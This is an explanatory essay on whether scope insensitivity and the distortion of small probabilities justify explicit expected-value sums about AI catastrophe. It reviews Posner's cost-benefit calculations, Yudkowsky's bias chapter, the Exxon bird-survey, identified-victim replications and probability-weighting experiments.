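# Scope insensitivity, innumeracy and the case for explicit arithmetic about AI catastrophe

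## The argument for doing the sum, and the reply to it

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency to value a harm or a benefit nearly the same however many lives, animals or places it affects. Innumeracy is difficulty in grasping, comparing or combining numbers, in this case very large and very small ones. Both are relevant to how people think about an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI causes the death of a large share of humanity. The probability of such an event is uncertain and perhaps small, but the death toll would be in the billions. If people handle both kinds of number badly, then how worried they feel is poor evidence of how worried they ought to be. Some writers conclude that people should write down the probability and the value of the outcome and multiply the two. Critics reply that people who do this still need a source for the numbers.

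The result of the multiplication is an expected value, which is found by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A bet that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. For a risk to life, the same sum gives expected deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people alive comes to 8 million expected deaths, eight times the certain loss of 1 million people. Few people feel that the first is worse, because a million certain deaths sounds like one of the worst events in history, while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds like something that won't happen.

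Economists compare deaths with the cost of preventing them by expressing both in money. They start from willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a stated benefit such as a smaller risk of death. Dividing that amount by the reduction in risk gives the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This figure is a value for small changes in risk, not for the life of any particular person.

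### The argument in premises

With those terms in hand, the case for calculating runs like this:

1. People's concern rises far more slowly than the number of lives at stake.
2. People distort small probabilities, sometimes treating them as zero and sometimes as much larger than they are.
3. People lose track of large numbers, so that a million, a billion and a trillion feel much alike.
4. Multiplication has none of these faults. Ten times the deaths, or ten times the probability, gives ten times the product.
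5. Therefore anyone who has to judge a catastrophic risk should calculate the stakes and not rely on how large they feel.

Premises 1 to 3 are psychological claims that experiments can test. Premise 4 rests on the moral assumption that harm ought to grow in proportion to deaths, although it looks like plain arithmetic. The product will seem too small to someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths in it, and too large to someone who thinks certain victims have a stronger claim than merely possible ones.

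The premises also don't establish whether people worry too little about AI or too much. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that some mental mechanisms push people towards acting on a risk and others towards ignoring it, and that the ease of recalling examples can do either. A calculation might therefore reveal an error in either direction, though the argument's defenders have mostly expected it to show that people worry too little.

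### Posner, Yudkowsky and Wiener

Richard Posner, a United States appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, made the argument at book length in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He worked through four risks: asteroid impact, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism, and an accelerator accident in which exotic "strange" matter consumes the Earth. He set superintelligent machines aside as a danger that needed decades more science. His diagnosis was partly psychological. In a talk that Resources for the Future summarised in *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he spoke of an "imagination cost": most people find such hazards too weird to take seriously. His remedy was cost-benefit analysis. Jonathan Wiener (2005), in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*'s *Book Reviews*, quotes him calling it "invaluable in cutting through the psychological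 and political fogs".

Posner's main tool worked backwards from current spending to a probability. Edward Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One* that Posner divided society's annual spending on avoiding a risk by the loss if the event happened. The quotient is the annual probability at which present spending would roughly equal the expected loss. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, society should spend more. The rule is crude because it ignores how much extra spending would reduce the risk. A risk that nobody can reduce deserves no spending, however large it is.

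The method works fairly well for asteroids. The world was then spending about $4 million a year on the problem. Posner supposed that a two-kilometre asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people, valued each life at $2 million, and got a loss of $3 quadrillion. Spending of $4 million a year therefore implies an annual probability of about 1 in 800 million. Astronomers put the actual probability near 1 in 250,000, which is some three thousand times higher. Parson, who is scathing about much of the book, finds this argument persuasive.

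Then Posner turned to a ten-kilometre asteroid that kills everyone. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled them to account for future people, valued each at $50,000, and got $600 trillion. By his figures, the extinction of humanity costs a fifth as much as an impact that kills a quarter of it, which can't be right. The error comes from the value of life, which Posner cut drastically for any risk of death below 1 in a million. Wiener reports in the 2005 review that Posner did this because people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. But the calculation was supposed to correct that habit of mind, and Posner had used it as an input.

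Posner knew that economic theory did not support valuing a life at only $50,000, and he meant the figure as a lower bound. If precautions are worth their cost at $50,000 a life, they are worth it at any higher value. That defence holds only where the precautions are worth their cost at the low figure. For the ten-kilometre asteroid, the low figure made existing spending look about right, while an ordinary value of life would have made it look far too small.

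Four years later Eliezer Yudkowsky made the psychology his main subject in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter of the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He reviews the evidence for scope neglect, including the well-known survey on saving birds from oil ponds, and attributes it to a limit of the brain, which "cannot multiply by 6 billion." He argues that no one can feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral. When a possible toll rises from 10 million deaths to 100 million, readers see one more zero but do not become ten times as determined to prevent it.

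Yudkowsky also suggests a problem beyond scope neglect. The worst catastrophes in recorded history killed tens of millions of people. When people consider larger ones, especially extinction, they seem to him to enter a "separate magisterium", a mode of thought that belongs with myth, prophecy and films. People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris, yet they discuss extinction calmly, even though it would kill everyone in Paris too. His explanation is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves.

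Scope neglect implies that concern levels off as deaths mount, while a separate mode of thought implies that concern may fall or turn into something else. The second idea would strengthen the case for counting deaths, but Yudkowsky calls it an anecdotal observation and notes that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

Wiener used the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for Posner's subject in his 2005 review and developed the idea in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener 2016). The older "tragedy of the commons" is the overuse of a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies often learn to manage this overuse because people notice the fish getting scarce, but they get no such warning of a rare catastrophe. Wiener names three sources of neglect: people can't call to mind an event that has never happened, mass death numbs them, and the law deters weakly when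 a disaster might leave no court to impose a penalty. As a result, experts worry about these risks more than the public does, whereas risk research usually finds that the public worries more than experts about vivid dangers.

Wiener also wants careful analysis because precautions carry risks of their own, a reason that has little to do with numbness. His review of Posner gives the example of an attempt to deflect an asteroid that breaks it into several pieces, each now more likely to hit. A person who writes out the outcomes has at least a chance of listing this one, which a person who only feels alarm will miss.

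### The reply

Even if the critics of intuition are right about all the psychology, multiplication is only as good as its inputs. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so the probability has to come from someone's judgement, which is subject to the faults described in premises 1 to 3. The value of a statistical life also depends on such judgements, because economists derive it from what people will pay to avoid small probabilities of death. Multiplication carries any errors in these inputs into the product without revealing them. If the probability is ten times too high, so is the product, and if the value is also ten times too high, the product is a hundred times too high.

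In the opening example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction outweighs the certain loss of 1 million people. At 1 in 8,000 the two are equal, and at 1 in 10,000 the ranking reverses. The ranking therefore depends on the kind of difference that, according to premise 2, people cannot feel.

Parson demonstrates the problem using the accelerator that Posner wanted to stop. On Posner's figures, the machine's benefits exceed its costs by about $400 million before the risk of annihilation is counted. Posner put that risk at 1 in 10 million a year, which adds an expected loss of about $500 million over the machine's life, so physicists should not run it. With the upper bound calculated by a team at the European laboratory CERN, 1 in 500 million, the expected loss drops to $10 million and they should run it. The American team's smallest bound reduces the loss to $10,000. But if the CERN bound is combined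 with an ordinary value of life, 40 to 100 times Posner's, the loss rises to between $400 million and $1 billion, which cancels the gain again. Each of these choices is defensible. Parson calls the numbers "so labile" that one can easily reverse the conclusion, and he suspects that people would construct such sums afterwards to justify decisions they had made on other grounds.

A precise answer also hides how little its author knew. Someone who reports 8 million expected deaths from AI doesn't tell her listeners how good her information is, whereas saying she was vaguely worried would have given them a rough idea.

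Yudkowsky supplies some of the best material for the reply. He recalls once giving a 90% chance that artificial intelligence would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By 2008 the statement struck him as gibberish, and he asks, "Where did I even get those numbers in the first place?" He also warns that when an expert puts the odds against something at a million to one, without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model, the right figure is probably nearer 20 to 1. He offers this only as a rough conversion, but in a sum about extinction with 8 billion lives at stake, changing the probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 20 raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 400 million.

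The sum can also fail when its inputs are not guesses. Yudkowsky writes that the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test "correctly solved the wrong equation". They left out a reaction in one isotope of lithium, so they expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen.

Defenders of calculation can reply that other people can check a published sum in a way they cannot check a feeling of dread. Only because Posner had published his sums could Parson find the odd value of life, a misstated figure for climate spending and a division error that put one probability out by a factor of ten.

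### What the evidence has to settle

The dispute mixes two complaints about intuition. The first is that people combine numbers badly, so that when they are given a probability and a death toll, their concern doesn't follow the product. Scope neglect is an example, since the people in the bird survey knew how many birds were at stake. The second is that people are bad at estimating the probability in the first place, as with the expert's figure of a million to one.

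If people are bad only at combining numbers, calculation solves the problem. If they are bad only at supplying them, it just makes the answer look more precise. If they are bad at both, calculation removes one source of error and leaves the other. It may even make matters worse, because a feeling that hardly changes with the numbers is also hardly affected when they are wrong. If an expert's estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, it will not much mislead someone who is about equally uneasy at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in a million, but someone who multiplies by it will get an answer that is off by the same factor.

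On a strong version of the argument, people should act on the result of the calculation, however strange it feels. On a weak version, they should first compare the result with their intuition and look for the cause of any clash.

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies judgement, reads Posner as defending something close to the weak version, in which economics informs decisions but does not dictate them. In his review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), he finds the argument weakest where it moves from sums to action, and asks how anyone can know that society does too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. Even Parson allows that doing the sum is a useful discipline, because it forces people to ask what a risky project is for.

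Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, made the case again in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. Drawing on a model by the economist Charles Jones, he argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean losing "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". He concedes that estimates of extinction risk rest on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement, and infers that the true risk may be higher than the estimate. That is possible, but sparse evidence can just as well produce an estimate that is too high.

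The weak version is easier to defend, but it becomes empty if a person may overrule any sum with a feeling. She needs some rule for when the feeling should give way. Yudkowsky offers the beginnings of one when he contrasts an expert's confident statement with a calculation from actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model. A lottery company can trust a probability of 1 in 100 million, because it would go broke if the figure were wrong. Estimates of asteroid risk come fairly close to that standard, since astronomers can count craters and track orbits. For bioterrorism, Posner's method implied a probability of two in a million a year, and Parson could counter it only with his own guess of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. AI catastrophe is in the same position as bioterrorism, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a probability.

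## Payment surveys and donation experiments: does concern grow with the number of victims?

The evidence for the first premise, that concern grows more slowly than the number of lives at stake, comes mostly from payment surveys and donation experiments. In a payment survey, researchers ask people how much they would pay to prevent a harm, and vary the size of the harm. In a donation experiment, people decide how much to give to one victim or to many. The best-known of these studies is about ducks and geese, and hardly any are about catastrophes.

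### Birds in oil ponds

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The same year, a United States appeals court ruled that damages for pollution could include lost "nonuse value" if it could be measured reliably. Nonuse value is what people would pay to protect animals and places they will never see. Economists had a method for measuring it, called contingent valuation, in which they describe a benefit to people and ask what they would pay for it. Exxon expected officials to use this method against it, and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether the method worked.

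Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, questioned 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The shoppers were told that migrating waterfowl die after landing in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. They were also told that the government could make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. Each shopper read one of three figures for the number of birds that died this way each year (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000), then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year for the netting.

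| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

These figures come from the 855 answers left after the team cleaned the data. The team compared the groups in several ways and found no significant difference.

Economists summarise such results with an elasticity, the percentage by which payment rises when the number of birds rises by 1%. The elasticity would be 1 if payment rose in proportion to the number of birds, and 0 if the number made no difference. Over the full range of the survey it is ln(88/80) ÷ ln(200,000/2,000), or about 0.02. At that rate, ten times as many birds would add 5% to the payment. The estimate is uncertain because the answers varied so much, from nothing to $1,550. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published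 means and standard deviations, runs from just below zero to about 0.1. People might therefore be willing to pay 50% more for a hundred times as many birds, but the data rule out anything close to a proportional increase.

In a second experiment, the team asked 1,607 shoppers about a plan to limit the damage from oil spills. People offered protection against all spills would pay no more than people offered protection against small spills alone, although the larger plan included the smaller one. The form of the question mattered far more. Asked to name an amount, 3% of people gave $1,000 or more, but 34% of a separate group said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000.

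Exxon stood to benefit from these results, since a method that produces the same value for 2,000 birds and 200,000 is a poor basis for a damages claim. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test, and his colleague Kevin Boyle wrote that Exxon put no pressure on the team.

The wording is a more serious worry than the funding. The team also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Someone who paid attention to the shares and not the counts would have read all three as "very few". In pretests, people had also often guessed what the policy would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them. The netting was the same in every version, so a shopper who guessed the cost had no reason to name a higher figure for more birds.

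### Why the number might drop out

Psychologists have several explanations for why payments stay flat as the number of victims grows. Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued in 1999 that people answer such questions by picturing a typical victim, here an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and then converting the strength of their reaction into dollars. The image is equally sad whether it stands for 2,000 birds or 200,000, so people offer similar amounts.

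Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had proposed a different explanation in 1992, that people who state a payment are buying moral satisfaction. On their account, a donor who gives $25 to a good cause feels she has done her part, and would feel the same if the cause were larger. Desvousges and colleagues report that economists who defended payment surveys criticised the questionnaires and experimental design behind that work.

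Other researchers think people respond to the share of a population that is affected rather than the number of victims. Small (2010) summarises research finding that people value saving a single life much less when the population at risk is large. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who did some of this research in 1997, called the effect psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle lights up a dark room but makes no visible difference in a bright one. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) gives the example of an event that kills ten people, which causes great concern in a community of 200 but much less in a population of many millions. The paper suggests that people have no ready scale for judging a number of lives, whereas a percentage clearly runs from 0 to 100. Paul Slovic has also used numbing to explain why the world keeps tolerating genocide.

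These explanations have different implications for an AI catastrophe. If people judge by a typical image, their concern will depend on which image comes to mind, which for AI may well be a scene from a film. If they are buying moral satisfaction, their payments reflect how they feel about giving more than how bad they think the harm is. If they respond to the share of people killed, extinction should alarm them most, because the share is 100%. This kind of numbing would make people neglect a disaster that kills 10 million people out of 8 billion, but it gives no reason to expect indifference to extinction.

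### Does payment rise enough?

The bird survey changed how economists work. In 1993 a panel of experts advising the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, asked for evidence that separate groups of people will pay more for a larger benefit. Economists call a check for this a scope test.

Many later surveys have passed the scope test. Richard Carson, one of the survey method's main defenders, has argued in a series of reviews that most careful surveys find payment rising with scope, and that poor design explains many of the failures. Boyle was less confident, writing in a 2010 foreword to the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues that a response to scope remained difficult to show. He put part of the blame on the test, because it can show each person only one level of harm, while shoppers can compare alternatives side by side. When people in surveys could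 compare several levels and choose among them, their answers tended to follow the scale more closely, although Boyle adds that those answers may also overstate what people would really pay by more.

Passing the test means only that researchers detected a rise in payment. If payment rose from $80 to $120 for a hundred times as many birds, a large enough survey would pass, yet the elasticity would be below 0.1. Critics consider a rise that small a failure. Defenders reply that economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more of a good thing, but not how much more.

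The defenders are right about the theory, and a sensible person's payments wouldn't be proportional to the number of birds saved. If they were, a household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000, which few can afford. Each additional bird may also be worth less. Someone who mainly wants the flock to survive has little reason to pay more in the 200,000 version, since even then about 98% of the flock is safe from the ponds.

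But these reasons can't account for payments as flat as the ones in Atlanta. Half of the shoppers offered $25 or less, and most households that can afford $25 can afford $50. The mean offer rose by only $8 for an additional 198,000 birds. For diminishing value to explain that, each additional bird would have to be worth, on average, about a thousandth as much as each of the first 2,000. It is hard to see why value would fall so sharply after the first 2,000 birds, which are only about one in every 4,000 on the route.

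Diminishing value is even harder to defend when the victims are people. A woman's death is no less bad for her because a million others die on the same day. A government might reasonably worry more about the first deaths in a small community because those deaths could destroy it, but that is an argument about the value of communities rather than of individual lives. Anyone who thinks each life counts the same has to accept that a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths, however much they would pay to prevent either.

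She can accept this without knowing whether she cares too little about the million or too much about the thousand. Small and colleagues make the same point about charity. They say there is no correct amount to give to a person in need, so nobody can show that people give too much to one victim or too little to many. The error is inconsistency, and people could correct it by caring less.

### One child or many

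In their first experiment, Small and colleagues paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey. They then handed each person a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, while others had a photograph and a short description of one little girl. People gave an average of $2.83 when the letter described the girl, compared with $1.17 when it gave the facts.

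Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. In that half, the girl received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson made donations nearly equal, almost entirely by reducing what people gave to the girl. If thinking about their inconsistency has this effect on people, advocates of calculation can't assume that calculating will make them more worried about large risks.

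Because one letter showed a girl's face and the other gave statistics, the girl's $2.83 can't by itself show that concern falls as the number of victims rises, although writers often cite it as evidence of this. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) separated the effect of number from that of identification by comparing a single victim with a group of eight, with and without pictures and other personal details. They found that the extra generosity towards identified victims was largely limited to single victims.

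These findings have not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with the girl in 2023 and found no effect. The replication database FORRT lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. By its figures, whether the letter showed a particular child accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment, leaving aside the effect of the lesson. In the replication, the estimate was zero to three decimal places, and the top of the 95% interval was 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans online and did not find the effect either.

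Evidence from outside the laboratory points in the same direction. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) examined real online donations and found that they contradict "compassion fade", the supposed fall in giving as the number of victims grows. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, from UK Fundraising, reports on a review in which the advantage of a single named beneficiary did not hold up in field experiments. Compassion fade may still occur among people with little attachment to a cause. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports it for environmental appeals, but only among non-environmentalists.

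The failed replications remove the most extreme version of the premise, that people care less about many victims than about one. That leaves very little support for the argument that the public must be numb to AI catastrophe because it cares more about one child than about a million.

They don't show that concern grows with numbers, though. In the replication, people gave about the same whether they read about one girl or about a famine. Total scope insensitivity could explain this, but so could sensible giving, because a donor's $5 buys roughly the same amount of food either way. The size of the famine is a reason to give more only if it changes what the money can achieve. The bird survey doesn't have this problem, because each household was paying for a programme that would save all 2,000 birds or all 200,000. The survey is therefore better evidence for the claim that people don't respond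 to numbers, even with its awkward wording.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that people think about extinction in a separate way, but noted that nobody had run experiments on the subject. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) ran several for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They describe people who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

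Parfit thought that this last step was the greater one, because it also destroys everything that humanity might have gone on to do. He expected most people to disagree, and they did. Other participants answered altered versions of the question, and their answers moved a long way:

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
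| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who get the plain question think mainly about the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the lost future. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for dying zebras and so think more about the species. The sterility version was meant to work the same way, but in the American sample the difference from the plain question fell just short of statistical significance.

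The plain result isn't another case of scope neglect. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and moving from there to extinction kills another 1.6 billion. A person who carefully counted deaths would call the first difference greater, since it is four times as large. A person equally horrified by any enormous death toll would also call it greater, because her horror wouldn't increase between the first catastrophe and extinction. Their answers to this question therefore don't distinguish them. The question measures how much people value future generations, which is a moral matter that counting present deaths can't settle.

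The reminder also said that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% of people and go on to a long future, while extinction would leave no future at all. Some participants may have taken this as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even so, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad after reading it. They may have thought about the future and decided that it mattered less than billions of deaths.

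The researchers also asked the plain question of people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without needing a reminder. This fits the idea that concern for the long-run future leads people to work on preventing extinction, but spending time among others who do that work could equally well produce the concern.

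*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to a scope test for extinction. The study asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk should become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 20%. Half of the participants had first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, and their median for extinction was 9.5%. Considering the smaller disaster first made extinction seem larger, as Boyle would expect when people can compare the two.

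The shift was still tiny compared with the difference in stakes, because extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. Even if the city was certain to die, a participant who cared in proportion to deaths would put extinction first once its probability reached 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The median answer after the comparison was still 760 times higher than that.

This gap may have causes other than scope neglect. Few people will type 0.0125 into a box that runs from 0 to 100. Some may doubt that governments can do much about extinction, or may think that nothing should come before people who are suffering now. The participants' stated thresholds also didn't seem to determine their priorities. When they weighed spending on extinction risks against spending on health care, education and three other issues, those who had seen the city gave extinction no significantly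 higher priority than those who hadn't. In a separate experiment, short training in expected-value reasoning also left priorities unchanged. The researchers listed advanced AI as just one of several possible causes of extinction, along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, so the answers are not about AI in particular.

### From payments to judgements of catastrophe

Coleman and colleagues also found that the priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on whether they consider it alone or beside other problems. In one survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and the median respondent thought the world should spend 11% of its income on it. In another survey, Americans ranked it sixth of eight issues, just behind law and order and ahead of transportation. The 11% is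 therefore an unreliable measure of what people think survival is worth.

The same caution applies to the $80 for the birds. The sum a shopper names depends on how bad she thinks the harm is, whether she expects the netting to work, whether she thinks paying for it is her job, what she can spare, and what people normally give to a good cause. Only the first has much to do with the number of birds. Shoppers could therefore offer about the same amount for each number of birds and still understand that more deaths are worse. They would probably have said so if anyone had shown them all three versions. In the British sample of Schubert and colleagues, 83% of the people who got the plain question put the outcomes in the expected order.

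Flat payments do show that a number has little effect on people who have nothing to compare it with. Most people who hear about AI catastrophe are in that position. They read in one article that it could kill millions and in another that it could kill billions, and they don't compare the two. The payments therefore partly support the premise about concern and numbers, but they measure how strongly people respond to a figure, not whether people can tell which figure is worse.

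However, payments are a poor source of values for a calculation. People tend to offer more in a survey than they actually pay, by a median of 35% in a review of 28 studies that Boyle cites. An analyst could correct for an error of that size. But the Atlanta survey would give her a value per bird of 4 cents per household from the shoppers who read about 2,000 birds and 0.044 cents from those who read about 200,000. These values differ by a factor of 90, and whichever she chose would enter her calculation as the value of a bird.

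## Laboratory experiments on small probabilities and large numbers

The shoppers in Atlanta read about birds that were certain to die without the netting. An AI catastrophe is only possible, so judging it involves a probability as well as a death toll. Psychologists and economists have mostly used gambles for money to study how people make such judgments, because they can compare the price a person puts on a gamble with its expected value. These comparisons reveal probability weighting, in which people choose as if a stated probability were larger or smaller than it is.

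### How much weight a 1% chance gets

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports the best-known measurement. They paid 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford $25 each for three one-hour sessions at a computer. The screen showed a gamble, such as a 10% chance of losing $200, and a list of sure losses. The student chose between the gamble and each sure loss, and a second, finer list then narrowed down the sure loss she found as bad as the gamble.

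By the median answers, a 10% chance of losing $200 was as bad as a sure loss of $23, slightly more than the expected loss of $20. A 90% chance was as bad as a sure loss of $155, well below the expected $180. The students gave too much weight to unlikely losses and too little to likely ones. They did the same with gains. A 1% chance of winning $200 was worth $10 to them, five times its expected value, and a 90% chance was worth only $131. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

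Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to these choices:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the choice, and g sets how far the two differ. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

For a 1% chance of loss, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. They add up to 1.0348, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a weight of about 0.040, so the person chooses as if the 1% chance were 4%. The same steps for other probabilities give these weights:

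| Stated chance of loss | Weight in the choice | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0072% | 72 |

When the risk falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, its weight falls less than fivefold. For very small probabilities the denominator is close to 1, so the weight is roughly p^0.69, and every further tenfold cut in risk reduces the weight by a factor of about 4.9. Someone who followed the curve down to the smallest probabilities would exaggerate a risk by a larger factor the less likely it was.

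Nobody has shown that people follow the formula at very small probabilities. The lowest probability in the 1992 experiment was 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only between 5% and 95%. Even at 1% the fit is loose. With the slight curvature they found in how people value money, the formula predicts that people will find a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing about $5, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing about $10. The median answers were $3 and $14. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

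A student who chose as if 1% were 4% had just read "1%" on the screen and presumably accepted it, so the weight isn't a belief either. The experiment tests how people use a probability they are given, and doesn't show how well they would have estimated it themselves.

### Rare events that people ignore

People often learn about a risk from experience, without reading a percentage. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read descriptions of gambles with people who explored the same gambles by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes. The readers chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while the button-pressers chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

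Much of the difference may come from small samples. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten, and someone who tries twenty times has an 82% chance of never seeing one that comes up one time in a hundred. Experience helps even less with extinction, because nobody can have lived through one. Everyone's sample consists of years in which AI did not kill most of humanity, and it would look the same whether the risk had been negligible or 1% a year.

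Outside the laboratory, people tend to buy too little insurance against rare disasters by the standard of economic theory, according to the research reviewed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). If they gave a 1% chance of disaster a weight of 4%, they would instead be willing to overpay for cover. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory catastrophe cover for the leading AI developers. He reports that studies of managers find similar biases in firms, though older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle such risks better. AI companies are young, and their industry has had no such catastrophe.

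A homeowner may go without insurance for reasons other than rounding a small risk down to zero. She may expect the government to help after a flood, which makes going without insurance fairly sensible. Trout also describes optimists who know the average risk but think their own is lower. A laboratory experiment can rule out the expectation of government help. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey reported auctions in which people bid for insurance against unlikely losses of money. The bids split into two groups, with some people offering almost nothing and others offering far more than the expected loss.

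One explanation of the split is that people don't think about the size of a small risk until it worries them. Trout cites research in which worry lowers the threshold at which people start to consider a very small risk. People below the threshold treat the risk as zero, while those above it treat it as a real possibility and may overpay. An average over both groups would describe hardly anyone, which is a reason to be careful with any average level of public concern about AI.

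According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), people mostly underweight or ignore a very unlikely event, but overweight it when somebody asks them to think about it. The post calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring a thing disturbs it. A researcher who asks people how worried they are about AI may therefore create some of the worry that she records. People can also give different answers when asked for odds instead of a percentage.

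### Outcomes that drown out the probability

The kind of harm also affects how sensitive people are to its probability. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a 99-fold increase in probability.

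The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for this tendency to focus on an outcome that provokes strong emotion and overlook how likely it is. The students in the 2001 study only imagined the shock, and answers about a few dollars are a poor guide to how people would treat a risk to their own lives. But if the finding carries over to AI, someone who vividly imagines human extinction will be nearly as alarmed by a probability of 1 in a million as by one of 1%. Someone who thinks the idea sounds like fiction may feel nothing at either probability.

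These findings support the premise that people distort small probabilities, but not the further claim that intuition gives too little weight to the risk of AI catastrophe. Someone who has read a figure of 1% in the news and finds it frightening is likely to give the risk too much weight, while someone who has used chatbots for years without incident is likely to give it too little. If the true probability is above 40% or so, the 1992 curve implies that people will underweight it even after reading it.

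The case for undervaluing is stronger when distorted probabilities are combined with the flat response to numbers of victims. In expected deaths, the 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is eight times as bad as the certain loss of 1 million people. Suppose a person gives that chance a weight of 0.84%, as the curve suggests, and her concern rises with deaths at an elasticity of 0.1, roughly the highest value consistent with the bird survey. The chance of extinction will then feel about one fiftieth as bad as the certain loss of a million. She exaggerates the probability more than eightfold, but this does little to offset how slowly her concern grows with the number of deaths.

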